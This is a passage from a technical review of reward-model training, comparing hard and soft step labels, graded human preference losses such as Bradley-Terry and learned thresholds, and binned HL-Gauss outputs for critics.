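The separate accuracies on wrong and correct solutions reveal a bigger problem.

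| Problems | Classifier, first error found | Regression, first error found | Classifier, correct solutions accepted | Regression, correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.1% | 58.0% | 95.3% | 89.6% |
| MATH | 48.0% | 60.8% | 90.1% | 74.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7% | 48.4% | 87.3% | 56.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 29.8% | 49.7% | 86.1% | 57.3% |

The regression model found more errors on every set, but it also rejected many more correct solutions. This would happen if both models could tell good steps from bad ones equally well and the regression model in effect had a stricter cutoff. The labels give a reason to expect that, because the classifier learned to give neutral steps the full score and the regression model learned to place them in the middle. The same cutoff would therefore reject more neutral steps when applied to the regression model's scores.

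This shift tends to raise the ProcessBench score, because a harmonic mean is higher for two similar accuracies than for one high and one low with the same average. On OlympiadBench, the score rose from 50.7 to 52.0 although the model accepted 31 percentage points fewer correct solutions. With a plain average of the two accuracies, the classifier would score higher on all four sets, and 65.7 to 61.8 overall. The plain average isn't necessarily the better measure, since locating an error is harder than accepting a correct solution. But a result that reverses with the choice of average is weak evidence that one model discriminates better. A fairer test would try every cutoff for both models and compare their best scores.

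Pisano and Navigli also ran comparisons in which they trained both models themselves. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B, the regression model scored 46.9 on ProcessBench and the classifier, again with "neutral" merged into "good", scored 45.3. On GSM8K, the regression model both found more errors (45.9 percent against 39.1) and accepted more correct solutions (91.2 percent against 89.1), which a shifted cutoff alone can't easily explain. But it scored slightly lower than the classifier on the two hardest sets. The benefit is probably real but much smaller than the 4.1 points in the first comparison.

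The benefit also seems to come from the third level rather than from squared error. When the researchers trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of Monte Carlo labels with only two levels, classification scored 30.6 and regression 30.4. The theory predicts such a tie when the labels are identical and only the loss differs. A team that prefers cross-entropy could keep the middle level by giving neutral steps a target of 0.5.

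### Labels from a planner

The same paper introduces a way to make graded step labels without people or continuations. Pisano and Navigli used a formal language to describe 11 kinds of planning puzzle, including stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi and delivering packages. A planner, a program that searches for the shortest solution, then labels each possible move.

| Type of move | Label |
|---|---|
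| The rules do not allow it | 0 |
| It makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| It forces the player to return to an earlier position | 0.5 |
| It is valid but not part of any shortest solution | 0.75 |
| It is part of a shortest solution | 1 |

The planner labeled about 985,000 steps from 14,714 problems. It can determine exactly whether the goal can still be reached, while a hard Monte Carlo label only estimates this. Its labels also don't depend on a particular model's skill.

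The spacing between the levels is still a choice, and so is part of the order. An illegal move gets the lowest label, below a move that ruins the puzzle. That makes sense for checking written reasoning, where an illegal move is a plain error. The reverse order might be better for a robot, since a move it can't carry out leaves the puzzle unchanged.

The researchers used templates to turn the moves into sentences and added them to existing training data. The ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 to 44.0 for the model trained on Math-Shepherd and from 60.6 to 62.9 for the one trained on PRM800K. On MR-Ben, a test that includes medicine, physics and logic as well as mathematics, the PRM800K model rose from 30.9 to 36.8. Training on planner labels alone gave a ProcessBench score of only 18.4.

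These gains are weak evidence about the effect of granularity, because the planner data also doubled the size of each training set and no version reduced the five levels to two. Exact labels from another domain clearly helped a model that had learned from noisy ones, but binary planner labels might have helped just as much.

### Keeping both signals

BiRM, a reward model built by Chen and colleagues, predicts both correctness and future success. One output estimates whether each step is correct and is trained on labels from DeepSeek-V3, a large language model used as a judge. The other estimates the chance of reaching the right answer and is trained on Monte Carlo labels. The score for a partial solution is the first estimate plus a weight times the second. The design comes from A*, a search algorithm that adds the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the cost that remains.

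In a preliminary test, a model trained on correctness was better at detecting errors early in a solution, and a model trained on future success was better later. This is probably because an early mistake leaves plenty of time to recover, so it may barely lower the chance of success. Near the end, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so correctness and future success nearly coincide.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, BiRM selected correct answers 68.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 66.3 percent for both a model of correctness alone and one trained on Monte Carlo labels alone. BiRM also led in beam search, where the reward model chooses which partial solutions to continue, but its average lead over the correctness model was only 1.3 points across sample sizes from 4 to 100 per problem. The smaller lead is a little surprising, because a forecast should help most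 when the policy still has to finish the solution. The smaller sample sizes may explain it, since the lead was 2.3 points with 100 samples. Part of the improvement in both settings could also come from combining two imperfect scores, which tends to reduce noise whatever they measure.

### Measuring each step against the one before

A soft label mixes the quality of a step with the difficulty of the problem. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, try to separate the two by dividing the success rate after a step by the success rate before it. They call this ratio relative progress, although it measures a change in success probability rather than the share of the work done. A step gets a label of 1 if the ratio is at least 0.8.

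Suppose the success rate on an olympiad problem is 0.1 both before and after a step. The ratio is 1, so the step gets a label of 1, but a rule requiring half the continuations to succeed would label it 0. If another step lowers the success rate from 0.9 to 0.2, the ratio is 0.22 and the step gets a label of 0, although the usual hard label would almost certainly be 1.

On ProcessBench, the model scored 75.2 with this label and 73.2 with the usual hard label. Requiring a ratio of at least 1 lowered the score to 72.3, probably because sampling noise pushes many harmless steps below that threshold. If a harmless step leaves the success rate at 0.5, a ratio estimated from 64 continuations before the step and 64 after it will fall below 1 nearly half the time, but below 0.8 only about 11 percent of the time. With only eight continuations before and after, the 0.8 threshold would reject about a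 third of such steps. Zhao and colleagues used 32 to 128 continuations per step, with the most for the hardest problems.

All of these labels are binary, so the experiment doesn't test soft labels. The two-point gain is also small compared with the effect of having GenPRM write out its reasoning and run code to check a step before judging it. A version trained to answer directly scored only 60.0.

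### Correcting the labels

Xie and colleagues keep correctness as the target and try to repair the hard labels in two stages.

1. For every continuation that reaches the right answer, a language model checks whether a later step explicitly corrected the step in question. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the car problem, the two recoveries no longer count, and the third step's hard label changes from 1 to 0.
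2. They train a reward model on the new labels and have it score the training data. Where its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label. They then train again, and repeat the process with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

The second stage addresses correct steps whose continuations all failed. If the reward model was trained on many similar steps labeled 1, it may give such a step 0.9 despite its label of 0, and the next round of training will use 0.9 as the label.

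| Training | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| After removing self-corrections | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| After repeated relabeling | 57.4 | 75.9 |

Both stages helped considerably, although the final best-of-8 score was practically the same as majority voting's 75.8. Relabeling data with a model's own scores can reinforce its mistakes, but the improvement on the human-labeled ProcessBench suggests that this did not outweigh the benefit here.

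The second stage also turns some hard labels into graded ones between 0 and 1. A label of 0.9 now means that the reward model is fairly sure the step is correct, not that 90 percent of continuations succeed. The final model, trained with cross-entropy partly on these graded labels, was much better at finding errors than the model trained on the original hard labels.

### Why the studies disagree

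The results fit together better when we consider what a value between 0 and 1 measures. When an annotator marks a step as neutral, the middle value describes the step itself, and merging it with "good" discards information about what ProcessBench tests. When three of eight continuations succeed, the value 0.375 also depends on how hard the problem is and how capable the model is. If the step is correct, 0.375 is the wrong label for its correctness, and a hard label of 1 is better. But 0.375 is the right forecast of whether this model will finish the problem, which is consistent with the small advantage of soft labels in BiRM's success output.

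This also explains why hard and soft labels tied on ProcessBench before filtering. If about a third of the hard labels are wrong about whether a step is correct, a model trained on them has little advantage over one trained on success rates. The same explanation doesn't account for the entropy-regularised study, where the aim was to select right answers and hard labels also did slightly better than soft ones. The likelier cause there is limited sampling, which makes the estimates noisy.

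None of these results favors either squared error or cross-entropy in itself. Only the Math-Shepherd comparison changed the loss while keeping the labels and the rest of training the same, and the two losses tied. In the entropy-regularised study, models trained by regression did worse than the usual ones, but they saw each step as a separate example, while the usual models learned from whole solutions. To separate the effect of the label from that of the loss, a team could train four models on the filtered Qwen data, one for each combination of hard or soft labels with cross-entropy or squared error. The Qwen team tested only two of these combinations, hard labels with cross-entropy and soft labels with squared error.

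## Human ratings and preferences for language models

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether a cover letter is persuasive. Reward models therefore learn from human judgements for most of what people ask of chatbots. Annotators can rate each answer on a scale or compare two answers to the same prompt. A comparison is binary if it records only which answer is better, and graded if it also records the strength of the preference, such as "slightly better" or "much better".

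### Five losses on two pairs

Reward models trained on comparisons usually use the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives two answers the scores a and b, the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator prefers the first is σ(a − b), where σ is the sigmoid function. The loss for a pair is the binary cross-entropy −ln σ(d), where d is the preferred answer's score minus the other's.

Suppose annotators rate two answers 4 and 1 and call the first much better. They rate another two answers 4 and 3 and call the first slightly better. A binary preference is the same for both pairs, so the plain Bradley-Terry loss treats them alike. Four other losses use the extra information:

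- The margin loss, −ln σ(d − m), subtracts the strength of the preference from the gap. Here m is 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better". It comes from Meta's Llama 2 team.
- The scaled loss, −m ln σ(d), multiplies by the strength instead. It comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024).
- Soft labels replace the certain preference with a probability q, and the loss becomes −q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln σ(−d). A team might set q to 0.95 for "much better" and 0.75 for "slightly better".
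- Regression drops the comparison and fits the ratings with squared error, which for the first pair is (a − 4)² + (b − 1)².

Suppose the reward model scores the answers 3.5 and 2.5 in both pairs, so the gap is 1. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap to widen (its slope with respect to d, with the average of the two scores held fixed). Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the learning rate can rescale a whole row.

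| Loss | Push, 4 against 1 | Push, 4 against 3 | Gap at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.27 | 0.27 | Never |
| Margin | 0.88 | 0.50 | Never |
| Scaled | 0.81 | 0.27 | Never |
| Soft labels | 0.22 | 0.02 | 2.9 and 1.1 |
| Regression | 2 | 0 | 3 and 1 |

With soft labels or regression, a "slightly better" label trains the model to keep the two scores close. The margin and scaled losses still push the scores apart, but with less force than for a stronger preference. Multiplying the loss by the strength m has the same effect as training on the pair m times, so a strong opinion counts for more than a weak one under the scaled loss. If half the annotators call A much better and the other half call B slightly better, the plain loss is lowest at a gap of 0, and the scaled loss is lowest where σ(d) is 3/4, a gap of 1.1 in A's favour.

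Regression is also the only one of the five losses that fixes the level of the scores. The other four depend only on d, which stays the same if 10 is added to both answers' scores. The best Bradley-Terry model that Wang and colleagues trained gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which were useful mainly for comparing answers to the same prompt. Their regression models mostly stayed within the 0 to 4 range of the training ratings. A team that filters data with a fixed threshold therefore has a reason to prefer regression, regardless of how the losses compare on accuracy.

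### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

Before 2024, nobody could compare the two approaches fairly with public data, because each dataset had either ratings or purpose-made comparisons. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia released both for the same answers. Each annotator rated two answers separately on a five-point scale, then chose one of six preference options, three favouring each answer, or rejected both answers as invalid. Annotators could not mark the answers as equally good.

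The ratings and preferences mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases, so comparisons contain distinctions that a five-point rating misses.

The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 questions in which the model has to score the better of two answers higher.

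| Training | Started from the language model | Started from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

With about 3,000 questions, a score near 93 has a standard error of roughly half a point, so tuned regression and the scaled loss effectively tied. The 1.2-point gap between the scaled and plain losses is more likely to reflect a real difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the data's format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in it, but the margin loss used the same preference strengths and did not improve the overall score.

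The best result came from training on ratings first and comparisons second, though the gain over regression was only 0.7 points. More training alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because training with the plain and margin losses started from the same regression model and did not improve on it. The comparisons more likely helped because they added information that the ratings lacked, as the 45.5 percent figure suggests.

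Graded preferences gave almost no gain when the team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on the comparisons without a reward model. On Arena Hard, a test with 500 difficult user prompts, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with a 95 percent interval of nearly three points either way.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider RewardBench no longer relevant for the strongest reward models. Top scores had passed 95 percent, and formatting gave away the answers to some questions. For example, the correct mathematical answer might be in a box and the wrong one after a heading. After a further adjustment to its weights, the 2024 team's best model had reached 94.1 on RewardBench. On the newer RM-Bench it scored 70.7 overall but only 48.0, below the 50 expected from guessing, on the hard questions, where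 the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted.

### Forty base models and a gap of 13 points

A year later, a much larger comparison gave a very different result. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained each of 40 chat models (0.5 to 10 billion parameters) twice, once by regression on the HelpSteer2 ratings and once with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on the matching preferences. Regression scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of the models, and its average lead across all 40 was 13 points. The largest gap was for Falcon3-10B, which scored 85.9 with regression and 57.7 with preferences.

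The answers came from the same collection, but the training data did not match in other respects:

- The preference models ignored the recorded strength, so they learned from one bit per pair. The regression models learned from five ratings of each answer, which makes ten numbers per pair.
- The preference data left out pairs that annotators could not separate, while the ratings of such pairs remained usable.
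- The preference models went through their data once and the regression models twice. One pass over the 6,766 training pairs in batches of 64 is about 106 updates, of which 20 were a warm-up. If each rated answer counts as one example, regression on the same pairs had more than 420.
- To turn five predicted ratings into one score, the team chose the weights that best reproduced the preferences in a validation set, so the regression models also got some help from preference data.

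Fourteen of the 40 preference models scored below 60, not far above guessing. That looks more like failed training than a limit on what models can learn from binary preferences, and Ahrabian and colleagues report more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 68.7 with their preference recipe and 83.2 with regression. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for eight passes over HelpSteer2 comparisons with the margin loss and reached 80.2. The two set-ups differ in more than the number of passes, but a Bradley-Terry loss clearly can do much better on such data than the 40-model study suggests.

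Ahrabian and colleagues expect the gap to close for stronger models, which would fit the near-tie at 70 billion parameters. But in their own results, the average gap was 5 points for the nine models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and 15 points for the rest. Their study is good evidence that regression is the safer choice for a small model on a small training budget, but it can't show whether ratings are better labels than preferences.

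### When a graded preference is also a probability

Soft labels require a number for judgments such as "slightly better." In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) put graded comparisons on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that, for any pair, the average label equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after a 1907 article about a competition in which 787 guesses at an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the actual weight.

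Suppose 80 percent of people prefer the first answer. The table shows one way for the labels on each scale to average 0.8.

| Possible labels | Labels given | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 in 80% of cases, otherwise 0 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 in 60% of cases, otherwise 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 in 20% of cases, otherwise 0.75 | 0.01 |

The average is the same on all three scales, so they lead to the same reward model with unlimited data, but the finer scales help when data are limited. A graded label of 0.75 can be turned into a binary one by tossing a coin that gives 1 three times in four, which adds noise but no information. Liu and colleagues analyze this effect using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data. They prove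 that any graded scale satisfying their assumption has a complexity no higher than the binary scale's and no lower than that of labels giving the exact share. The theorem doesn't quantify the benefit or how many fewer labels a team would need.

Their experiments suggest that the benefit can be substantial. They treated the preferences implied by a strong 27-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth and generated labels at four levels of detail. They then trained each of two small models five times on each kind of label. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which was not in the training data.

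| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle level, but on held-out pairs from the training dataset the differences were no more than about half a point. The assumption was also guaranteed to hold, because Liu and colleagues generated the labels to have the right average and added the noise in the binary labels themselves, at random. The experiment is therefore a good test of the theorem but provides little evidence about human annotators.

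People may not behave as the assumption requires, because how strongly people prefer an answer is different from how many people prefer it. If two answers are identical except for a typo, nearly everyone will prefer the clean one and call it slightly better. The share who prefer it is close to 1, but the average label is 0.75, so a model trained on these labels would predict that a quarter of people prefer the typo. Reading the label as a probability is the same mistake as reading 80 percent progress as an 80 percent chance of success. Liu and colleagues propose changing the instructions so that "slightly better" explicitly means that 75 percent of people would prefer the answer. That makes the label a probability by definition, but it requires annotators to estimate how many people would prefer each answer, and they don't test whether annotators can do this.

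In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues studied ties, which many teams throw away. They kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties from none to all. Accuracy on the training distribution rose slightly with some ties. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no clear pattern, with Gemma scoring 83.2 percent without ties, 84.9 with a quarter and 82.8 with half. Training only on ties failed, because a model can fit them by giving every answer the same score.

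### Counting votes

Asking several people and counting their votes estimates the share more directly. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft preference label as an estimate of this probability, for instance 0.7 if seven of ten annotators prefer the first answer. Votes avoid the typo problem, but they are expensive. With only three annotators and a true share of 0.7, the standard error of the estimate is 0.26.

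The paper uses these labels to train policies directly and argues that this requires treating near-ties differently. If the label is 0.5, ordinary cross-entropy changes the policy until it prefers neither answer, even though both may be good and need no correction. The proposed loss multiplies the gap between the two answers by 2q − 1, where q is the soft label. A label of 0.95 keeps 90 percent of the gap, a label of 0.55 keeps 10 percent, and a tie has no effect. In experiments with labels simulated by a language model, this loss produced better policies than ordinary soft labels, especially when most labels were only moderately confident.

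The argument does not apply to reward models, which should give two equally good answers similar scores. A tie is therefore useful evidence, and a loss that ignores ties would discard it.

### Learning where each level begins

Margins, multipliers and soft labels all require someone to choose numbers for the levels. Afsharrad and colleagues let the training choose them. They borrow ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, in which cut-off points divide a continuous score into levels. Here the score is the gap between the two answers, with a negative gap meaning that the second answer is better. Seven levels, from "much worse" through "equal" to "much better", need six thresholds. The model assumes that random noise shifts the gap before the annotator picks a level, so

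probability of a level = σ(upper threshold − d) − σ(lower threshold − d).

Suppose training has placed the positive thresholds at 0.5, 2 and 4. "Slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 2, and "much better" covers gaps above 4. At a gap of 1, "slightly better" has a probability of 0.35 and "much better" has a probability of 0.05. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the level the annotator chose.

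| Gap between the scores | Loss, 4 against 1 ("much better") | Loss, 4 against 3 ("slightly better") |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.05 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 3.31 |

Widening the gap helps in the first pair and hurts in the second, as with regression, but nobody had to choose 3 and 1 as the target gaps.

The paper's other loss treats each threshold as a separate yes/no question (is the gap above this point?) and adds up the six cross-entropies. A prediction that is wrong by three levels gets three of the answers wrong, and each wrong answer adds to the loss. Both losses need a penalty on large thresholds. Without one, a model that puts every training pair in the right level can always lower its loss by scaling up all scores and thresholds by the same factor, so training would never converge.

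Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two Nvidia datasets and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench. This gives twelve results per loss, which the averages below weight equally.

| Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned thresholds, mirrored around zero | 71.1% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 69.4% |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 69.1% |
| One question per threshold | 68.0% |
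| Learned thresholds, not mirrored | 67.6% |
| Soft labels | 66.8% |

The best version requires "much better" and "much worse" to have the same threshold with opposite signs. It beat all three older losses in seven of the twelve cases, and ranged from 4.1 points ahead of the best of them to 3.9 behind. Its average lead of just under two points is modest for results this uneven. The other two versions also learned their thresholds but did worse on average than hand-picked margins, so learning the thresholds is not enough to produce a gain.

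The paper also reports that the average score gap in wrongly ordered pairs on RewardBench fell by 87 percent compared with plain Bradley-Terry. This figure is hard to interpret because the two losses put scores on different scales. Dividing every score by ten would shrink these gaps by 90 percent without changing any ranking. The number of errors, which fell from 433 to 282, doesn't depend on scale, but that comparison leaves out the losses that use strength.

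Learned thresholds let a reward model predict how strong a preference is. On 448 test pairs, the mirrored version chose the exact level 29.7 percent of the time and came within one level 72.5 percent of the time (the paper's introduction gives about 85 percent). Models trained with the older losses and given thresholds afterward reached at most 16.1 and 48.7 percent. But those baselines are very weak. In the data that Wang and colleagues collected in 2024, 22 percent of pairs averaged out to no preference and another 33 percent to a slight one, so always answering "equal" would be exactly right about 22 percent of the time and within one level about 55 percent of the time, if the test pairs are similar. The baselines may have done poorly because the fitting moved the thresholds without rescaling the scores.

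### Does "slightly better" mean the same to everyone?

One objection to graded preferences is that annotators may agree on which answer is better but not on how much better. The raw labels in *HelpSteer2-Preference* give this some support. Agreement among annotators was 0.489, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements most, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa rose to 0.878 in the published dataset after the team kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair, dropped the 10 percent of pairs where even those were far apart, and then dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero. Because this filtering removed disagreement, the higher figure describes the cleaned labels, not how consistently people use the scale.

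Weak preferences may also be more sensitive to things other than quality. Annotators favoured the second answer in 41.6 percent of pairs and the first in 36.5 percent. "Slightly better" judgements account for 3.7 points of this 5.1-point gap. Presentation order may have swayed annotators when the answers were close, although stronger models may also have written more of the second answers.

Groups of annotators can also differ in how strongly they state their preferences. In the 40,476 comparisons that Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected, judgements on general, scientific and programming prompts clustered around "better" in both directions, while those on multilingual prompts clustered around "equal". A different company supplied the multilingual annotators, and the researchers suggest that it may have encouraged more cautious judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Neither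 explanation fits all the evidence, because the company that supplied the other annotators had also collected the 2024 dataset, which clusters around "equal", and the programming prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones. The scaled loss gives a "much better" three times the weight of a "slightly better", so a group that uses stronger words has more influence on the reward model.

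Some teams respond by using fewer levels of preference. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta collected four levels for Llama 3, then merged the top two and discarded the rest. This removes the least reliable labels, but also the pairs that could train a reward model to distinguish good answers from slightly better ones.

Learned thresholds are a partial remedy. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted varying shares of the labels, up to all of them, by one level, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for clean labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones also did no harm. Thresholds can adjust for a habit that all annotators share, but one set can't fit both a cautious annotator and a bold one. Fitting both would require separate thresholds for each annotator or group, which the experiments did not include.

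None of this shows that a binary label would have been better. In 2024, the scaled loss beat the plain one with preference strengths from these same annotators, but that comparison used cleaned labels. A test on the raw labels, where the noise is greatest, is still missing.

### Plain classifiers

A reward model can also learn from comparisons by classifying each answer separately. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, label each answer 1 if it won its comparison and 0 if it lost, then train an ordinary classifier on these labels. The classifier's output before the sigmoid serves as the reward. In the earlier example, the answers rated 1 and 3 would both get a 0, so this method keeps even less information than a binary preference.

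A classifier trained this way estimates how likely an answer is to beat a randomly chosen opponent. Better answers win more often, so the scores can still rank answers correctly, which is enough for best-of-N selection. The Bradley-Terry model is also trained to predict the win probability for each pair, which may be harder than the task requires.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea in more than 12,000 training runs. An existing reward model simulated the annotator, with mistakes more likely when two answers were close in quality. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 answers. Classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models and lost less accuracy as the error rate rose towards 38 percent, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

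The runs trained small networks or decision trees on fixed numerical summaries of each answer, whereas the other studies fine-tuned the whole language model, so the 10 percent figure may not carry over. The simulated annotators also gave only binary preferences, so the runs did not test how a classifier compares with losses that use preference strength. Sun and colleagues improved results further by comparing answers to different prompts, because such answers tend to differ more in quality and the simulated annotator made fewer mistakes. A person might find these comparisons much harder, for example when deciding whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre poem.

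## Binned outputs as a third choice between regression and classification

With a binned output, a team can keep graded labels and still train the network as a classifier. The team divides the range of scores into bins and trains the network with cross-entropy to predict a probability for each bin. The final score is the average of the bin values, weighted by those probabilities.

### Three ways to encode 0.63

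Suppose ten equal bins cover the range from 0 to 1, with centres at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The network computes a raw number for each bin, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. The label must also be converted into ten target weights, one for each bin. If qᵢ is the target weight of bin i and pᵢ is its predicted probability, the loss is −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ. Its slope with respect to bin i's raw number is pᵢ − qᵢ, the same form as for binary cross-entropy.

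A one-hot target puts all the weight on the bin that contains the label. A two-hot target splits the weight between the two nearest bin centres so that the weighted average of the centres equals the label. For a label of 0.63, those centres are 0.55 and 0.65. The label lies 80 percent of the way from the first to the second, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. An HL-Gauss target (HL stands for histogram loss) centres a normal curve on the label and gives each bin the area under its part of the curve. The table uses a standard deviation of 0.75 bin widths, the default in *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024).

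| Bin centre | One-hot | Two-hot | HL-Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average over all bins | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The one-hot target rounds the label, here by 0.02 and by up to 0.05 for a label at the edge of a bin. It also ignores the order of the bins, so a wrong guess in the next bin gets the same loss as an equally confident one at the far end of the scale. HL-Gauss penalises the closer guess less.

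These bin centres keep predictions away from the ends of the scale. No prediction can average more than 0.95, so a finished task can never score 1. HL-Gauss gives a finished task a slightly lower average, 0.93, because half of a curve centred on 1 falls outside the range and the remaining half is rescaled.

### What the bins keep

A binned model can distinguish an input whose label is 0 half the time and 1 the other half from an input whose label is always 0.5. A model with a single output learns to predict 0.5 for both, under either of the usual losses. The binned model learns to put half its probability in the lowest bin and half in the highest for the first input, and nearly all of it around the middle for the second. The two distributions still have the same mean, apart from small errors at the ends of the scale.

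Bins would also distinguish the two opening moves in the cup task, where move A succeeded half the time and move B always stopped at 0.8. B still has the higher average, but A has more probability in the top bin, so a team that only cares about finished tasks could rank moves by that bin. However, graders who disagree about identical attempts produce the same two peaks as an outcome that depends on luck, so the cause can't be determined from the spread alone.

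This requires at least three bins. With two, centred on 0 and 1, the two-hot target for 0.63 puts a weight of 0.63 on the upper bin and 0.37 on the lower, so the loss is binary cross-entropy with a label of 0.63.

### Large gains on moving targets

Much of the enthusiasm for bins comes from work on value functions, networks that predict the total future reward from a given situation. Their labels are less stable than those of a reward model. In Q-learning, a common method, the label for an action is the reward just received plus the discounted value that a recent copy of the network predicts for the best next action. The labels are therefore affected by chance and by the network's own errors, and they change as the network trains.

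Farebrother and colleagues replaced squared error with HL-Gauss in several existing systems. Across 60 Atari games, HL-Gauss clearly outperformed squared error, while two-hot targets did worse. A simulated robot that learned to lift 17 kinds of kitchen object from 500,000 recorded episodes reached 67 percent higher peak performance with HL-Gauss. The advantage also tended to grow with network size. When one network learned 40 games from recordings, performance kept improving with extra capacity under HL-Gauss but stopped improving under squared error.

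HL-Gauss lost most of its advantage over squared error in two further experiments. The Atari games normally repeat the player's previous action 25 percent of the time, whatever the player chooses. When the researchers switched this off, the two losses performed about equally. In the second experiment, the network estimated the value of the fixed policy that had produced the recordings, so the labels no longer depended on a changing choice of best action.

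A reward model's labels don't change during training, so the gains are likely to be smaller than those on Atari. But the labels are often noisy, and when the researchers added random noise to the rewards, performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error. Their chess experiment is closer to reward modelling because its labels were fixed scores from the chess program Stockfish, and HL-Gauss beat one-hot targets on it. They left out squared error because an earlier study had found it worse than one-hot targets on the same task.

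### Why bins help with fixed labels

Imani and colleagues studied ordinary regression, in which the labels are fixed. In one of their four datasets, the target is the position of a CT scan image along the patient's body. The binned models had 100 bins.

| Training | Average error on new images |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.176 |
| One-hot | 0.335 |
| Two-hot | 0.103 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.098 |

Rounding explains most of the gap between one-hot and HL-Gauss, since two-hot targets, which don't round, nearly close it.

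HL-Gauss kept its advantage over squared error when the researchers fixed the network's features at random values and trained only the last layer. Its error was 2.7, compared with 9.3 for squared error. This is evidence against the popular explanation that predicting a whole distribution forces the network to learn better features of its input. The researchers also gave a squared-error network the distribution as a second task, which did not help.

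HL-Gauss did change the training itself, as the error fell faster and the gradients varied less between updates. This supports the explanation that HL-Gauss makes optimisation easier, and implies that bins can help even when a team uses only the average.

Binned outputs do not always help. In forecasting experiments with transformers, the architecture behind language models, models trained with squared error had a lower average error on all four datasets than those trained with a binned loss. The test measured mean squared error, which favours models trained to minimise it, but the result is still a reason to compare both losses before switching to bins.

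### A test on language models

*Start Classifying* (2026) applies bins to language models trained on mathematics with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm. In PPO, a second network, the critic, predicts the eventual reward from each point in a solution. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the critic estimates the probability of success, much as an outcome reward model does. PPO then makes each step more or less likely in proportion to the actual reward minus the critic's prediction. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.2 and the critic predicts 0.6. A success then counts for 0.4 instead of 0.8 and a failure for −0.6 instead of −0.2, so the policy learns too little from its rare successes.

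The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five critics that differed only in their output and loss. The HL-Gauss critic had 101 bins from −0.1 to 1.1. The bins extend below 0 and above 1 so that most of the Gaussian curve stays within their range when the label is 0 or 1. The table shows results averaged over five sets of competition problems.

| Critic | Correct attempts | Problems solved at least once in 256 attempts |
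|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.9% | 38.5% |
| Binary cross-entropy | 15.5% | 45.7% |
| One-hot | 14.9% | 43.6% |
| Two-hot | 17.6% | 45.0% |
| HL-Gauss | 18.7% | 48.1% |

HL-Gauss also beat squared error with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B (17.2 against 15.3 percent), and on tasks where the model could run code (39.2 against 37.5) or use a search engine (47.1 against 44.9). The benefit is probably real, since HL-Gauss gained about two or three points in four comparisons.

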